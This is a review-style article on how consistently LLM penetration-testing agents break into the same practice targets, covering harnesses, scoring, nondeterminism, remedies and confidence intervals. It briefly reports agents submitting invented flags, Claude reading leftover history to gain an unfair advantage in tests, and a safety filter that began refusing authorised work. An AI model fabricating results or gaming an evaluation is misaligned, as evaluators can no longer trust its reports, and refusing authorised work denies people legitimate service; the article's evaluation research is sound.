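# How reliably AI agents break into the same target: run-to-run variation in LLM penetration testing

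## What is an AI penetration test, and what does it mean to repeat one?

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. Testers look for weaknesses as an intruder would, break in where they can, and report how they did it so that the owner can fix the weaknesses. Since 2023, researchers have been giving this work to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, by letting the model issue commands to a computer and read the output. Given the same instructions and the same server, a model may break in on one attempt and miss the flaw or stop early on the next. How much the results vary matters to organisations that want to test their own systems this way, and to evaluators who must judge how dangerous a model is from a limited number of attempts.

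A 2008 guide from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the procedure for human testers. In the planning phase, the testers agree on rules and goals with management and do no testing yet. In discovery, which practitioners usually call reconnaissance, they scan the network, identify the services on it and compare software versions with databases of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they exploit a flaw to get in, then use that access to read data, raise their privileges or move on to other machines. They report throughout. A first exploit seldom gives full control, so the testers return to discovery with what they have learned. According to NIST, most tests involve looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one would. Two attempts to find and exploit such a combination can diverge at many points.

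Human tests are also expensive. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Sichuan University, puts the usual price between $2,500 and $50,000 and reports that about 71% of projects have to fit into a single week. The price and the time limit are much of the reason people want to automate these tests.

### The agent loop

In this field, an agent is a language model running in a loop. It issues a command, reads the output and decides the next step. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the prompts, executes the commands, sets the limits and keeps the log.

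The loop can be very simple. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Getting pwn'd by AI*, wrote a Python script at TU Wien that told GPT-3.5 to imagine being an ordinary user on a Linux machine who wants administrator rights. The script executed whatever command the model proposed, showed it the output and asked for the next command, without end. An independent researcher, Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, built a fuller version for a study of 400 runs:

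1. The harness sends an opening prompt with the agent's role, the target's address, the available tools and the phases to work through.
2. The model replies with its reasoning, one command and a label for the current phase.
3. The harness checks the command against a short list of dangerous ones, rejects it if the model has left a placeholder unfilled, and otherwise executes it with a limit of five minutes.
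4. The harness returns the output and asks the model to analyse it and choose the next action.
5. The loop stops when the model declares the attack complete, when it refuses to continue after the first two steps, or when it has used up 25 steps.

Erdem's harness also tells the model to move on if it repeats itself three times or, in most phases, stays too long. Erdem acknowledges that this pushes runs towards completion, so the figures describe the model and the harness together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* takes the same view of agent testing in general. The harness can have a large effect. When Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source frameworks with one DeepSeek model on the same web challenges, Cruiser scored 42 and LuaN1aoAgent scored 83.

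### Practice targets

Repeated attacks on a live system would be risky and usually illegal, so researchers use deliberately vulnerable targets. The best known is Juice Shop, an insecure online shop from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. It contains flaws from every category in OWASP's "Top Ten" list of web risks, arranged as challenges of varying difficulty, and a score board records which ones a visitor has solved. OWASP offers it for training and for testing security tools.

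Other targets differ mainly in how much of a real attack they include. Peng and colleagues distinguish capture-the-flag puzzles (one isolated problem with one answer), complete single machines, networks of several machines, collections of published vulnerabilities, and exercises that cover a single stage of an attack, such as raising privileges. A high success rate on puzzles is weak evidence that an agent can break into a network, where it must use the passwords and access it gained on one machine to attack the next.

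Many of these targets have published solutions, which are probably in the models' training data. A model that has memorised a walkthrough may well succeed more often and more consistently than it would on an unfamiliar system. To reduce this problem, XBOW, a company that sells an AI penetration tester, commissioned 104 original challenges, and Peng and colleagues drew their targets from that set.

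### How evaluators score a run

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the target hides a string of characters, called the flag, and the agent succeeds by submitting it. The check is easy and exact, provided that the harness compares the submitted string with the real flag. Peng and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 frameworks reported an invented flag at least once, often after mistaking encoded text for the flag. Switching to stronger models did not fix this. An evaluator who relied on the agent's report would count such runs as break-ins.

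Other evaluators look for verified access, though their criteria vary in strictness. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), a University of Virginia study of two generations of the PentestGPT agent, required proof of administrator access, the contents of a named file, or direct evidence that the agent had executed code on the target. Erdem's study counted the web shop as exploited once an attack tool reported that one of its inputs was open to database injection (inserting database commands through a form or web address), even if no data was taken out.

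The third measure is the reported finding, which is what the client receives. It is the hardest to score because someone has to decide whether the flaw is real and whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

A yes-or-no score can hide a lot of progress. Lovelace and colleagues made checklists of subtasks for two of their machines, using at least two independent walkthroughs for each, and gave credit only for steps with proof in the log. Their older system never solved either machine, but it completed about half the subtasks.

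### What a true repeat holds fixed

A configuration is one fixed combination of model, settings, prompt, harness and target. A run is one complete attempt by the agent from a fresh start. The success rate is the probability that one run of a configuration reaches the goal, and evaluators estimate it by dividing successes by runs. The estimate is meaningful only if the configuration stays the same across runs, and it can change unintentionally in several ways.

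| What to hold fixed | How it can slip |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider updates the model behind an unchanged name |
| Settings | Erdem intended one temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its next token), 0.3, for all four models; a missing parameter left one of them at 1.0 |
| Prompt | Someone rewords or reformats the instructions midway |
| Harness | Erdem's kept the whole conversation for one model and about five exchanges for the other three |
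| Tools | An update changes what a tool detects or how it prints its results |
| Target state | Files, accounts or locked passwords remain from an earlier run |
| Limits | Step caps, time limits or spending limits differ between runs |

In Erdem's study, temperature and conversation length differed between models, which weakens comparisons between models more than comparisons between repeated runs of the same model. Erdem shortened the conversations on purpose, to stay within limits on how much text a model can take in, but found the missing temperature setting only in an audit of the code after the runs had finished.

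Target state needs the most care, because what one run leaves behind can affect later runs. Anthropic describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history left by earlier attempts. Leftovers can also make several runs fail for the same reason, and then ten runs provide less information than ten independent ones. Peng and colleagues cleared the agent's memory and restored the target's original image before every test. Erdem redeployed the server for each batch of runs, so changes could still carry over between runs within a batch. Even a restart may not be enough. Juice Shop resets itself on startup, but OWASP notes that score-board progress is then restored from browser cookies.

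Evaluators must also decide in advance which runs to exclude. Lovelace and colleagues exclude a run if the target malfunctioned, the network failed or the model's provider cut it off, which is reasonable because these are equipment faults. They also exclude runs in which the agent was still making progress when its step budget ran out. Erdem counts runs that exhaust the budget as failures, so the two rules can give quite different success rates from the same logs. Erdem's rule is better for measuring a success rate, because the budget is part of the configuration and an agent that needed more steps did not get in. Lovelace and colleagues' rule makes sense for their purpose, which was to assess the quality of the agent's reasoning.

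### Variation between runs and other variation

Changing the prompt, the model or the target also changes results, and these kinds of variation are easy to confuse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes consistency, which is whether an agent behaves the same way under identical conditions, from robustness, which is whether its performance holds up when someone rewords the instructions, injects a fault or alters the environment.

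Suppose an evaluator runs model A and model B once each against the same server, and only A breaks in. A may be the better attacker, or each may succeed half the time and A was lucky. To tell which explanation is right, the evaluator has to run each configuration repeatedly and measure how much the results vary. Testing a prompt change also takes repeated runs, because even a small change can alter an agent's whole course, and a single run before and after it cannot show whether the new wording or chance was responsible.

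### Three kinds of consistency

Runs can agree in several respects. Outcome consistency measures how much they agree on whether the attack succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues compute it for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half succeed. An agent that never breaks in scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The score also tends to overestimate consistency when there are few runs. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average over five runs, instead of 0.

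Route consistency is how closely the steps an agent takes agree from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues measure it both by how often each type of action occurs and by the order of the actions. Across 15 models, on general assistant and customer-service tasks, agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order much more. These results don't show whether penetration-testing agents follow the same pattern, though nothing about penetration testing suggests a stricter order.

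Finding consistency is the degree to which runs report the same vulnerabilities. None of the Princeton measures covers this, but a penetration test needs it because the list of flaws is the product. An invented example shows how the three kinds of consistency can differ. An agent attacks the same web shop three times, trying to reach the administrator's account.

| Run | Reached the account | Flaws reported | Route |
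|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Database injection, exposed backup file | Read the backup file, then attacked the login form |
| 2 | Yes | Database injection | Went straight to the login form |
| 3 | Yes | Exposed backup file, weak administrator password | Read the backup file, then guessed the password |

Outcome consistency is perfect, but no two runs took the same route and no flaw appears in all three reports. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can break into this shop has a clear answer. But if the shop's owner had only the second report, they would fix the login form and leave two other flaws open.

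### Agents and scripted scanners

Organisations already use automated tools whose results vary far less between runs than an AI agent's. A vulnerability scanner works through a fixed list of checks. The ZAP project, which maintains an open-source web scanner, tests one of its crawlers against a list of pages it should find in Juice Shop, and the crawler finds 91% of them. Anyone who repeats that test with the same versions should get nearly the same result, with the same pages missing. A tester who knows what a scanner misses can cover those gaps by other means, but an agent may miss different things from one run to the next.

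Scanners are regular, but NIST points out that they check only for the possible existence of a vulnerability and raise many false alarms, whereas a penetration test confirms the vulnerability by exploiting it. An agent can also confirm a vulnerability this way, and it can try a password from one service on another without anyone having written a rule for that. The distinction is less clear when the agent runs a scanner itself, because the scanner's fixed checklist could then supply much of the result. Lovelace and colleagues therefore forbid their agents to use any tool that performs most of the assessment on its own.

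### Early observations, 2023 to 2025

Happe and Cito saw this variation in early work, when they ran their GPT-3.5 script tens of times against one vulnerable Linux machine. The agent routinely gained administrator rights, but single runs were "not stable". The commands, their order and the vulnerabilities identified all changed between runs. The results converged over longer runs or when they pooled several runs. They suspected that the model was focusing on one aspect of the system and neglecting the rest, a pattern they also knew from human testers. They contrasted this with LinPEAS, a script that goes through a hand-written list to find ways of gaining higher privileges on a Linux machine. In one run GPT-3.5 proposed using LinPEAS but failed because it invented the download address.

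They published no counts, so we don't know how unstable the runs were or how many it took for the results to settle. Even if the pooled results converge, so that the list of flaws stops growing, each run may still find only part of that list.

Two years and several model generations later, *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) still listed "missing reliability" among the obstacles to wider use. The models could find vulnerabilities, but several runs of one prototype against the same test system found different ones. Some of the evidence came from the group's own attacks on a simulated company network, and some came from the security researcher Sean Heelan, who gave OpenAI's o3 model the same prompt and the same piece of Linux code 100 times. It identified a serious flaw in 8 of those attempts. Happe and Cito also note that running the agent again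 to compensate takes time and money and, in a test meant to stay hidden from the defenders, gives them another chance to notice it.

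## Why do two runs on the same target differ, and can the difference be reduced?

Some of the variation between runs comes from chance in how the model picks its words. The rest comes from the provider's servers, the tools, the target and the harness. Most of these causes have a remedy, but researchers have measured the effect of only a few. Some remedies can make an agent more consistent by making it fail every time.

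### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every possible option, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

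Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to scanning every port on a server (the numbered channels on which its services listen) and a 40% chance to scanning only the common ones. At temperature 1, these chances are unchanged, and two runs make the same choice 52% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the chances become 69% and 31%, and the runs agree 57% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always takes the more likely option, so in principle the runs always agree.

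Lowering the temperature should make runs more alike, but it can also make the agent less successful. An agent that always takes the option it rates most likely will fail on every run if that option is wrong for the target. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a drop of this sort in tests of agents that repair software bugs. One model, DeepSWE-preview, fixed 31.4% of the bugs at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at 0. Another, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at 0.

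High temperatures can also lower scores. An international network of AI safety institutes tested two openly released models, E and F, on capture-the-flag tasks for *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), with ten attempts at each task. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E issued 142% more distinct tool commands and its average score fell by 39%. Model F was less sensitive, probably because its other settings kept it from sampling very unlikely tokens, while Model E's did not. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 67% of the web challenges at every temperature tried. However, these results are averages, which can stay the same even when individual runs differ.

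The right temperature therefore depends on the model, and the institutes suggest a quick trial on a few representative tasks before the full test. The results for Model E and DeepSWE-preview show that temperature can systematically raise or lower success rates. This contradicts Erdem, who ran one of four models at the wrong temperature and argues that the mistake does not systematically shift them. Some models, including OpenAI's o1, don't offer a temperature setting.

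### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits of precision, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240.

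Many engineers blamed processor cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that this plays almost no part when a model generates text, and that the following happens instead:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch.
2. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its long sums.
3. A different division means a different order of addition, and so slightly different rounding.
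4. Where two tokens are almost tied, the rounding decides which one comes out ahead.

An agent's next command can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server. To measure the effect, the company asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, for 1,000 replies to one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match in full less than 8% of the time. The replies were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

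When the server added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This change slows the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some optimisation.

Only the server's operator can make this change, so an evaluator who rents a model depends on the provider. Even with this change, an agent's input would vary between runs, because it reads tool output containing times, process numbers and session identifiers that differ every time. Thinking Machines tested single replies, not agents, so the benefit for penetration testing is unknown.

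Perfectly identical runs would also not show how often an agent succeeds. If an agent breaks in half the time, removing every source of chance would make it always succeed or always fail, and a trivial change to the prompt might reverse that result. Identical runs would still help with debugging and audits, because others could reproduce the log.

Evidence suggests that agents' results still vary considerably between runs at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on 500 repair tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was never smaller at temperature 0 than at the usual setting. Each score is an average over 500 tasks, so even if every task were a fair coin toss, the standard deviation of the score would be only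 about 2.2 points. The measured values at temperature 0 were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, so the outcome of many individual tasks was still far from certain.

### How an early difference grows

Before each decision, the model reads the agent's earlier commands and their output, so once two runs differ, their later decisions are based on different information. Bjarnason and colleagues compared logs token by token and found that runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and went on to different strategies. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) expect the same of penetration testing, where an agent makes many model calls in sequence. Most of them work for Ethiack, an automated security testing company.

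Runs can differ in which ports the agent scans. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scanned every port in one session, the thousand most common in another, and its own list of "common" ports on another task. On one target, the vulnerable service was on an unusual port, and Claude Code found it only after several narrower scans. A run that found something distracting on a common port could have used its whole budget there.

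Many differences between runs don't affect the outcome, since two commands may return the same information, or an agent may try the right idea second instead of first. But in the safety institutes' exercise, differences between runs often did change the outcome. Of the 79 tasks in one set of challenges, Model F solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same on 39.

Runs on the same target differ partly because agents recover poorly from a wrong turn. Lovelace and colleagues look for failures that include "fixation", in which the agent keeps trying variations of a tactic that doesn't work. Model E repeated an identical tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts. Model F did so in 12.4%, and it gave up in about 40% of its failed runs. Failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of a wrong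 turn because the failures include more of the hard tasks.

### How likely are two runs to match throughout?

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, give an upper limit on how often two runs can match from start to finish. They provide their own testing platform, Inspectra, and became interested in the problem when two customers rescanned unchanged code and got different numbers of findings.

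Suppose a run contains L decisions that involve chance, and at each one, a second run that has matched the first so far makes the same choice with probability at most κ. The probability that the two runs match throughout is then at most κ^L. With 100 decisions and κ = 0.99, this limit is about 37%, so the two runs will usually diverge at some point.

| Chance that each decision recurs | 50 decisions | 100 decisions | 200 decisions |
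|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.995 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

When mismatches are rare, the limit on the chance that a whole run repeats depends almost entirely on the number of decisions multiplied by the mismatch rate, so reducing either one by the same proportion helps about equally. With 100 decisions that each have a 99% chance of repeating, halving the number of decisions raises the limit from 37% to 61%, and so does halving the mismatch rate from 1% to 0.5%. Removing a decision is the extreme case of making it predictable, since it raises the chance of a repeat to 1. The formula therefore does not support Noumi and colleagues' conclusion that the number of decisions matters "exponentially more" than how predictable each one is, or that taking decisions away from the model should help far more than lowering the temperature.

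Their practical advice may still be right, but for a different reason. Fixed code can replace dozens of decisions at once, whereas lowering the temperature may do little and may reduce the number of successes. Only experiments can settle whether this holds in practice, and Noumi and colleagues did not measure κ or L for any agent.

It also matters which decisions the engineer moves into fixed code. If a run has 90 routine decisions that each recur 99.9% of the time and ten difficult ones that each recur 80% of the time, two such runs match throughout in about 10% of cases. Moving 50 of the routine decisions into fixed code raises that figure by less than one percentage point, while moving the ten difficult ones raises it to 91%. But the difficult decisions are often the ones people want a language model to make.

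### Different routes to the same result

Two runs don't have to match to be equally useful. Wang, Gu and colleagues, in *PTFusion*, a study from two Chinese universities, tested a penetration-testing system of their own five times on each of six vulnerable machines. It succeeded every time, but its routes varied a good deal. They measured this with a Reasoning Similarity Score, which works as follows:

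1. Take the sequence of reasoning steps from each of two runs.
2. Align the sequences, allowing one to stretch where it took longer over the same thing, and add up the distances between the matched steps. This technique is known as dynamic time warping.
3. Compute 1 / (1 + total distance). Identical runs score 1, a distance of 1 gives 0.5, and a distance of 2 gives 0.33.
4. Average the result over all pairs of runs.

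One machine scored about 0.61 and four others about 0.33. Scores are hard to compare across targets because the formula adds up distances along the run without correcting for its length, so longer attacks tend to score lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that routes are most alike on simple targets, but the two machines they describe as relatively simple scored about 0.33, and the one that scored about 0.61 is among those they call more complex.

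The perfect success rate also needs some caution, because the team wrote prompts for each machine that pointed the model towards details worth noticing. These hints could keep the outcome steady while the route varies, and an agent facing an unfamiliar server would not have them.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026), an independent researcher, tried to find out which differences in an agent's route harm its results. The study ran six models at temperature 1.0, ten times on each of 19 everyday office tasks such as searching email and arranging meetings, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so all the variation came from the models.

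Yagubyan compared pairs of runs by their tool sequences and by their arguments, the details the agent passes to each tool. The sequence score is calculated by counting how many tools one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence into the other's, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1. For example, "search, read, reply" and "search, reply" score 0.67. The argument score is the share of arguments that two runs have in common at each step. The average score was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments.

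Similar sequences from run to run also predicted success. Combinations of model and task that had them were correct 90.2% of the time, and the others 61.2%. Variation in the arguments had no significant relation to success, probably because much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

This probably does not carry over to penetration testing. Many attacking agents have only one tool, a command line, so the sequence of tools differs between runs only in length. The important differences are in the arguments, such as which ports to scan, which page to attack, or which password to try. A measure for these agents would have to group commands by purpose and treat a change of port range as important and a change of output format as trivial.

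Yagubyan also found that when runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time, and proposed comparing only those steps with a reference run as a quick check. But the tasks took only two or three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps where runs could first differ. In a 50-step penetration test, this check could miss many differences that start later.

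Vague requests produced more variation than clear ones. Arguments scored 0.52 when the request was deliberately ambiguous and 0.72 otherwise. An instruction to find a way into a server is very open. A narrower brief, such as testing one login form for one kind of flaw, might make runs more alike, but it would cover less of the system. Yagubyan did not test this on attacks.

### Causes outside the model

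Evaluators who restore the target before every run need to reset the attacking machine as well. Some tools save their results for a given address and reuse them later, so a new run can start with results from an earlier one. None of the studies here measured how much variation these resets remove.

A fault in the test environment can produce varying results even when it is the same in every run. In one of the safety institutes' tasks, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file. All ten attempts faced this error, and it caused four of them to fail. In another task, the test machine could not reach a file on the internet, and both models failed all ten times. Those consistent failures are not evidence of the models' ability. A keyword search for signs of such faults flagged 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. These figures are rough, since a word like "timeout" can also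 appear in a log when the environment is working properly, but they are high enough to justify reading the logs of failed runs before attributing the failures to the agent.

Time limits add variation when a tool finishes just before the deadline in one run and just after it in the next. A longer limit helps only if the agent can use the extra time. The institutes doubled the limit on how much text a model could process in an attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, and gained almost no extra successes. Model E had been hitting the old limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder set of tasks, but it had been repeating itself without making progress. Both models tested were modest, and stronger agents may use a larger budget better.

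If the model's provider returns an error, the harness can wait and resend the same request without adding anything to the conversation. This is better than discarding the run, because long runs make more requests and are therefore more likely to hit an error, so discarding would remove too many of them. A long outage can also leave the remaining runs concentrated in one period, as happened to one model in Erdem's study. None of these studies tested how much retries reduce the variation.

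A provider may also change the service without notice. Noumi and colleagues describe a component that began refusing authorised work it had done a week before, because the provider had updated the safety filter. They recommend requesting a dated version of the model instead of the latest one, but that would not have prevented this change, which was in the filter. They also suggest running a short set of standard tasks at the start of every campaign, which would have detected it. Finally, they advise keeping a second provider ready so that a testing service can keep running, but runs with a different model don't count as repeats.

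The last of these causes is that many harnesses drop the oldest part of the conversation to stay within the model's limit on text. Noumi and colleagues calculate that a model with room for 200,000 tokens, 12,000 of them taken up by instructions, would start losing its early findings in the seventh phase of work if each phase added 28,000. Two runs that make the same discoveries can then retain different ones because a tool printed more text in one of them. If the harness kept only a 1,500-token summary of each phase, about 125 phases would fit. But summaries lose details too, so Noumi and colleagues recommend storing essential facts, such as a working password, word for word outside the conversation.

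Their numbers are illustrative, but some experiments suggest that better memory helps. Peng and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 logs and identified memory management as a key factor in how well these systems perform. Wang and colleagues' system keeps a structured record of information about the target and a list of its past actions. On one machine it succeeded in all five runs with both, but in only three of five when they removed either one. With so few runs, the difference could be luck. On another machine, the version without the list of actions failed every time, repeating the same faulty commands.

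### Fixed code and standard reports

The best-measured remedy is CheckMate, the system presented in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, which takes much of the planning away from the language model. Its developers wrote a library of attack actions, each with the conditions it requires and the results it may produce. For example, attacking a certain application requires that an earlier step has found it. A conventional planning program works out which actions are possible at each point, and the model picks one. The system fills in details such as the target's address from its records, and uses fixed rules to read tool output wherever the format allows.

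The developers compared CheckMate with Claude Code by running each task three times.

| Measure | CheckMate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which all three runs succeeded | 100% | 75% |
| Variation in cost (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.129 | 0.451 |
| Variation in time (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.093 | 0.325 |

Cost and time varied only about 30% as much with CheckMate. In one example, CheckMate broke in after three steps, while Claude Code abandoned several promising approaches and needed 26.

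This result should be read cautiously because CheckMate's developers ran the comparison themselves, with only three runs per task. The targets came from a collection of published vulnerabilities, many of which have ready-made attack modules that the library could include, so an unknown flaw in a company's own software would be a harder test. CheckMate also succeeded more often, which in itself makes results more consistent. If Claude Code's success rate was the same on every task, succeeding in all three runs on 75% of tasks corresponds to a success rate of about 91% per run, so a fairly small improvement in skill could account for much of the gap in the first row. The steadier cost and time are better evidence that the structure itself reduces variation.

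Noumi and colleagues propose similar measures: sorting files by rule before they reach the model, limiting the number of turns, and requiring the model to give its internal answers in a fixed format. They have not measured the effects of these measures. A turn limit could make outcomes less consistent if it stops some runs shortly before they would have succeeded. In Inspectra, they leave the temperature unfixed and accept the variation because it makes the system explore more widely.

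Noumi and colleagues also standardise the report. Code removes duplicate findings, sorts the rest in a fixed order and takes each severity rating from a table instead of asking the model again. To compare two reports, they suggest dividing the number of findings that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Standardising removes differences in wording and presentation, so two runs that took different routes can produce the same report, but it can't add a flaw that one of the runs never found. It also works only if the code recognises when two descriptions refer to the same flaw. They have not fully solved this problem, because agents keep giving new names to things they have already reported.

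## How many runs does it take to measure a success rate?

An agent can take a different route on every run and still have a stable success rate. If each run of a configuration has the same probability p of success, and no run affects another, the number of successes in n runs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The probability of exactly k successes is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, multiplied by p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The formula doesn't depend on which route the agent takes or why it fails, so researchers can measure how often it breaks in even when it behaves erratically.

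The binomial distribution also shows how much luck affects a small test. An agent with a true success rate of 50% breaks in exactly five times in only 25% of ten-run tests, and fewer than three or more than seven times in 11%. The typical error in a measured success rate, or standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n runs. At a true rate of 50%, that is 16 percentage points for ten runs, 9 for 30 and 5 for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

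### Drift and dependence between runs

These calculations are unreliable if the success rate changes during the test. Erdem checked for this by correlating run order with success and by comparing the first half of each model's runs with the second. For one of the four models, the rate of successful database injection fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the second 50, probably because the provider's servers were overloaded. The combined rate was 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 77%, which excludes the rates for both halves. The interval combines periods of high and low success, so it is a poor guide to what another evaluator would find on an ordinary day.

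In a test of only 30 runs, comparing the two halves of 15 would detect a fall this large, from 84% to 54%, less than half the time. Evaluators should therefore record when each run started as well as checking the totals. When they compare two agents, they can also alternate between them, so that a temporary problem affects both. Erdem ran each model's 100 attempts as one block, and the overload affected only one model.

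Runs can also depend on one another if the evaluator does not fully reset the target and the attacking machine. In Erdem's study, the database injection tool kept results from earlier runs, so 398 of the 400 runs started with them. Erdem estimates that this shortened each run by 5 to 30 seconds without changing the number of steps, so it probably did little harm. On a harder target, one lucky discovery could be saved and make many later runs succeed. One warning sign of such dependence is overdispersion, where success counts vary more from batch to batch than the binomial distribution predicts.

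The evaluator's choice of when to stop can also bias the result. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 20%, and the evaluator runs it until it first breaks in, then divides one success by the number of runs. The resulting estimate averages 40%, twice the true rate. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this bias.

### Confidence intervals for a success rate

A measured success rate needs a range around it. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions of the whole test. The textbook version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, and calculates the standard error from that same rate. This works badly for small tests. One success in ten runs gives a range from −9% to 29%, and zero successes in ten gives a range from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the agent can never succeed.

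The Wilson interval, which Erdem used, avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that true rate instead of the observed one. For s successes in n runs, with z = 1.96:

- centre = (s + z²/2) / (n + z²)
- half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(s(n − s)/n + z²/4)

For 5 successes in 10 runs, with z² = 3.84, the centre of the interval is (5 + 1.92) / 13.84, or 50%. The half-width is 1.96 / 13.84 × √(2.5 + 0.96), or 26 percentage points, so the interval runs from 24% to 76%. For 1 success in 10 runs, it runs from 2% to 40%.

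| Runs | No successes | Half succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–28% | 24–76% | 72–100% |
| 30 | 0–11% | 33–67% | 89–100% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 40–60% | 96–100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on 80,000 simulated sets of 3 to 100 yes-or-no results. The textbook interval was too narrow at every size. Even with 100 results, its 95% version covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, also did poorly. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method treats all success rates as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. For 5 successes in 10, it gives a range of 23% to 77%, almost the same as Wilson's. The simulations favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the even spread it assumes. However,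 Bowyer et al. report that it generally did no worse than the textbook method when that assumption was wrong.

The number of runs should depend on what the evaluator wants to know. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 20 points either way takes about 21 runs, to within 10 points about 93, and to within 5 points about 381. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time will still fail every run in 35% of ten-run tests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, an evaluator needs 29 failures in a row. A limit of 5% requires 59, and a limit of 1% requires 299.

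### How many runs published studies use

Most published studies have used far fewer runs. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers describing 18 attack prototypes. It reports between one and six runs per model, with a mean of 4.6 and a median of 5. However, its table lists one study with ten runs and gives no number for four others, and the mean is 4.6 only if the ten-run study is included.

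They recommend at least five runs because the reviewed papers did about that many, but they don't calculate how precise five runs are. Three successes in five runs give an interval of 23% to 88% for the success rate, so the agent could fail usually or only rarely. Five successes in five, which Wang and colleagues obtained on each of their machines, give an interval of 57% to 100% for a single machine.

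Five runs can show that an agent is able to break in, since that takes only one verified success, and they often reveal faults in the harness. They are too few to measure how reliably the agent breaks in.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose agent A breaks in 8 times out of 10 and agent B 4 times out of 10. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that chance alone would split the 12 successes between the two agents at least this unevenly. That probability, the p-value, is 0.17. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not, even though A succeeded twice as often. Nine successes against four gives 0.057, which is still slightly too high. With 30 runs each at the original rates, or 24 successes against 12, the p-value falls to 0.003.

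Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison. The evaluator draws many plausible success rates for each agent, based on its results, and counts how often A's is higher. If A succeeds in 8 of ten runs and B in 4, the probability that A's rate is higher is about 96%. That sounds much stronger than a p-value of 0.17, but the 95% range for the difference still includes zero. Evaluators should choose their method before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever gives the more striking number.

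Before starting, they also need to know how large a difference the test could detect. The usual measure of the size of a difference between two success rates is Cohen's h:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂), ignoring the sign

The formula stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where success rates vary less by chance, so a given difference in percentage points is easier to detect. Power is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when a real one of the stated size exists. For 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold, each agent needs about 15.7/h² runs.

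| Cohen's h | Example from 50% | Example from 95% | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (large) | 50% and 14% | 95% and 66% | 25 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 50% and 26% | 95% and 79% | 63 |
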